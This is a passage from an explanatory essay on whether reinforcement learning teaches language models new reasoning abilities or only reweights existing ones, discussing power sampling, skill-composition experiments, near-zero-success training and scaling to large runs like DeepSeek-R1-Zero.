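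A small example shows how power sampling differs from low-temperature sampling. Suppose one possible response begins with *a* and has a probability of 0.4, while three begin with *b* and have a probability of 0.2 each. With α = 2, power sampling gives *a* a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and *b* a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it favours *a*. Low-temperature sampling gives *a* the same weight but squares the total probability of *b*, which gives 0.6² = 0.36. It therefore favours *b*, even though each response that begins with *b* is less likely than the one that begins with *a*.

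A program cannot list every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate power sampling with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a draft *x*, and the program picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point, which gives a new draft *x′*. It accepts the new draft with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

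where *p* is the base model's probability for a draft and *q*(*x′* | *x*) is the chance of proposing *x′* from *x*. The response grows in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten rewrites at each stage. No part of this procedure checks an answer. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B include HumanEval, a programming test, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Method | MATH-500 (%) | HumanEval (%) | GPQA (%) |
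|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO with correct rewards | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

The untrained model could reach most of the GRPO score on MATH-500 through changes in sampling alone. GRPO added 28.9 points, power sampling added 25.2, and lowering the temperature added 19.4. The same model had scored 72.2 per cent without a chat template in an earlier experiment, so some of these gains probably come from ability that the standard prompt had suppressed.

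Power sampling beat GRPO by ten points on MATH-500 with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, but this comparison is less impressive because the GRPO training run was poor. GRPO had raised the model's MATH-500 score by only 0.6 points and had lowered its HumanEval score from 21.3 to 13.4 per cent.

Power sampling also uses about nine times as many tokens per answer. Reinforcement learning requires extra compute only during training, and the trained model then answers with ordinary sampling. This is a good practical reason to use reinforcement learning even if it teaches nothing new.

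With *k* attempts per problem, power sampling solved more problems than GRPO for every *k* above 1, and at large *k* it matched the base model. This is expected, because power sampling only reweights what the base model already writes. GRPO's remaining 3.7-point lead on MATH-500 with a single attempt might reflect a new skill or better sharpening, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish them.

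### Combining skills the model already has

A more direct test gives the model tasks that require it to combine skills it has only used separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, but left out every problem that needed both. The models often scored above 69 per cent on each skill alone, but almost always failed problems that required both. On problems that needed a different kind of strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

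Reinforcement learning on combined problems does not always teach a model to solve them. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of calculations in a finite field (a number system with a limited set of elements), where each result fed into the next. Training on chains of three to five parts brought large improvements if the model had first imitated worked examples of two-part chains, but none if it had learned only the separate calculations.

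The researchers note that this conflicts with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan et al., 2026), which reports that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. The results may differ because the models varied in how often they combined the skills by chance before training. A model that did so once in 50 attempts would sometimes earn a reward for it, while one that never did would not. Neither result on its own shows whether this is the reason.

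Training on combined tasks seems to help more than training on their parts. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while practice on separate skills might not be enough for combined tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems in which the answer to one question became part of the next, then used chains of three questions to compare them with models trained on ordinary problems.

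| Model size (billions of parameters) | Ordinary training (%) | Training on two-question chains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 69.4 |
| 8 | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| 14 | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| 30 | 58.5 | 78.4 |

The models had never trained on three-question chains, so the gains show transfer. But a chain magnifies small improvements in reliability. If the three parts are independent, raising the success rate on each from 74 to 89 per cent raises the success rate on the chain from about 40 to about 70 per cent. The four-billion-parameter model may have become more reliable on individual questions without learning anything new about connecting them.

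Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, avoided part of this problem by examining the structure of solutions. They used Countdown, the number game from the backtracking experiments, and drew each solution as a tree of operations. After reinforcement learning, models solved games with more numbers than they had trained on and used tree shapes that had not appeared in training. The models mastered shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on trees that branch heavily to the right, such as *a* − (*b* × (*c* + *d*)). Trees of the same depth differed in difficulty, which longer practice alone would not explain, so the models were probably reusing smaller solutions as parts of larger ones.

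The clearest gain beyond a base model's abilities still comes from Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiments with small models, where reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems the base model could almost never solve.

### Starting from zero

Clay and colleagues studied cases where the base model's success rate is close to zero or has been pushed down to it. Their simplest task was to produce one particular film quotation. They compared a reward for the exact quotation with a graded reward that rose as the model's text needed fewer single-character changes to match it.

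| Model | Before training (%) | Exact-match reward (%) | Graded reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | over 98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ordinary reward worked at a starting rate of 3.5 per cent, although the model made little progress for about the first 40 steps. At a starting rate of about half a per cent, the graded reward helped considerably. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts, and neither reward changed that.

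Reciting a quotation is not reasoning, so they repeated the comparison on one problem from AIME 2025. It asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The expression factorises:

$$(3x + 2y)(4x - 3y) = 0$$

The first factor gives 67 pairs and the second 51. Both include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9 per cent of 128 attempts. Training with a reward for the correct answer raised this to 10.2 per cent. The researchers then used a larger model to give partial credit for five steps, from setting up the factors to subtracting the repeated pair. An answer of 118, which results from skipping the subtraction, earned 0.6. Training with this reward raised the success rate to 92.2 per cent.

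They conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviours that the base model hardly ever produces. The result supports a narrower claim, because a model that succeeds in 3.9 per cent of its attempts has a pass@128 above 99 per cent, so by that measure it could already solve the problem. The detailed reward also contained an outline of the solution, unlike the usual reward for a correct answer, and the model was tested on the same problem it was trained on.

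The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of the model to avoid the correct response, which lowered its success rate to zero. Neither reward raised the rate again. But with partial credit, the copy's average reward rose to about 0.6, which is the reward for answering 118 or for completing all five steps with a wrong final answer. The copy had apparently relearned much of the reasoning while still avoiding the number 117, so it is a poor stand-in for a model that lacks the skill. The only case of zero success in a model that had not been fine-tuned to fail is Qwen3-8B's failure to recite a quotation.

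As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* also argues, something other than an ordinary reward has to supply the first successes on such problems. Partial credit can do this if the model gets partway to a solution. Worked examples and a series of easier problems can also do it, and both add information that a reward for the final answer does not contain.

### From small experiments to large training runs

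Most of the weak-reward experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and a few hundred training steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 685 billion parameters and trained on about 17 times as many responses as each model in Shao and colleagues' 300-step runs.

A longer run can reinforce rarer behaviours. One that appears in 1 of every 100,000 responses would appear about three times in Shao and colleagues' run and about 53 times in R1-Zero's. Training also changes the model that produces the next responses, so its effects can compound. Suppose a solution needs five independent moves, and training on easier problems raises the rate of each from 1 to 50 per cent. The whole solution then goes from once in ten billion attempts, which is too rare to find in practice by sampling the base model more, to about once in 32.

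A short run on a few thousand problems gives this process little time to work, so the small experiments are good evidence about the effects of a few hundred training steps but much weaker evidence about the limits of reinforcement learning.

Direct evidence is mixed and covers models only up to about 32 billion parameters. At that size, Yue and colleagues found that base models still caught up with the trained models, while Wen and colleagues found that training gave a lasting advantage once they also checked the reasoning. Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in QwQ-32B, so the weak-signal effect is not confined to small models. But results from small models do not always carry over to larger ones. Lyu found that answer format explained most of the multiple-choice gain at seven billion parameters, but almost none in a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different recipe.

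Results from a model with 32 billion parameters also may not apply to one with 685 billion. Wen and colleagues note that DeepSeek found the R1-Zero method did not work well on a 32-billion-parameter model, although distillation did. Wen and colleagues suggest that the smaller base model reasoned soundly less often before this training, so the rewards had less sound reasoning to reinforce.

None of these studies compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3-Base at large *k*, although DeepSeek has published both models. Sampling each model 1,024 times on each of 30 new contest problems would produce 61,440 responses, about 1 per cent of the number R1-Zero generated during training. Checking the reasoning in the correct responses would probably be harder than generating them.
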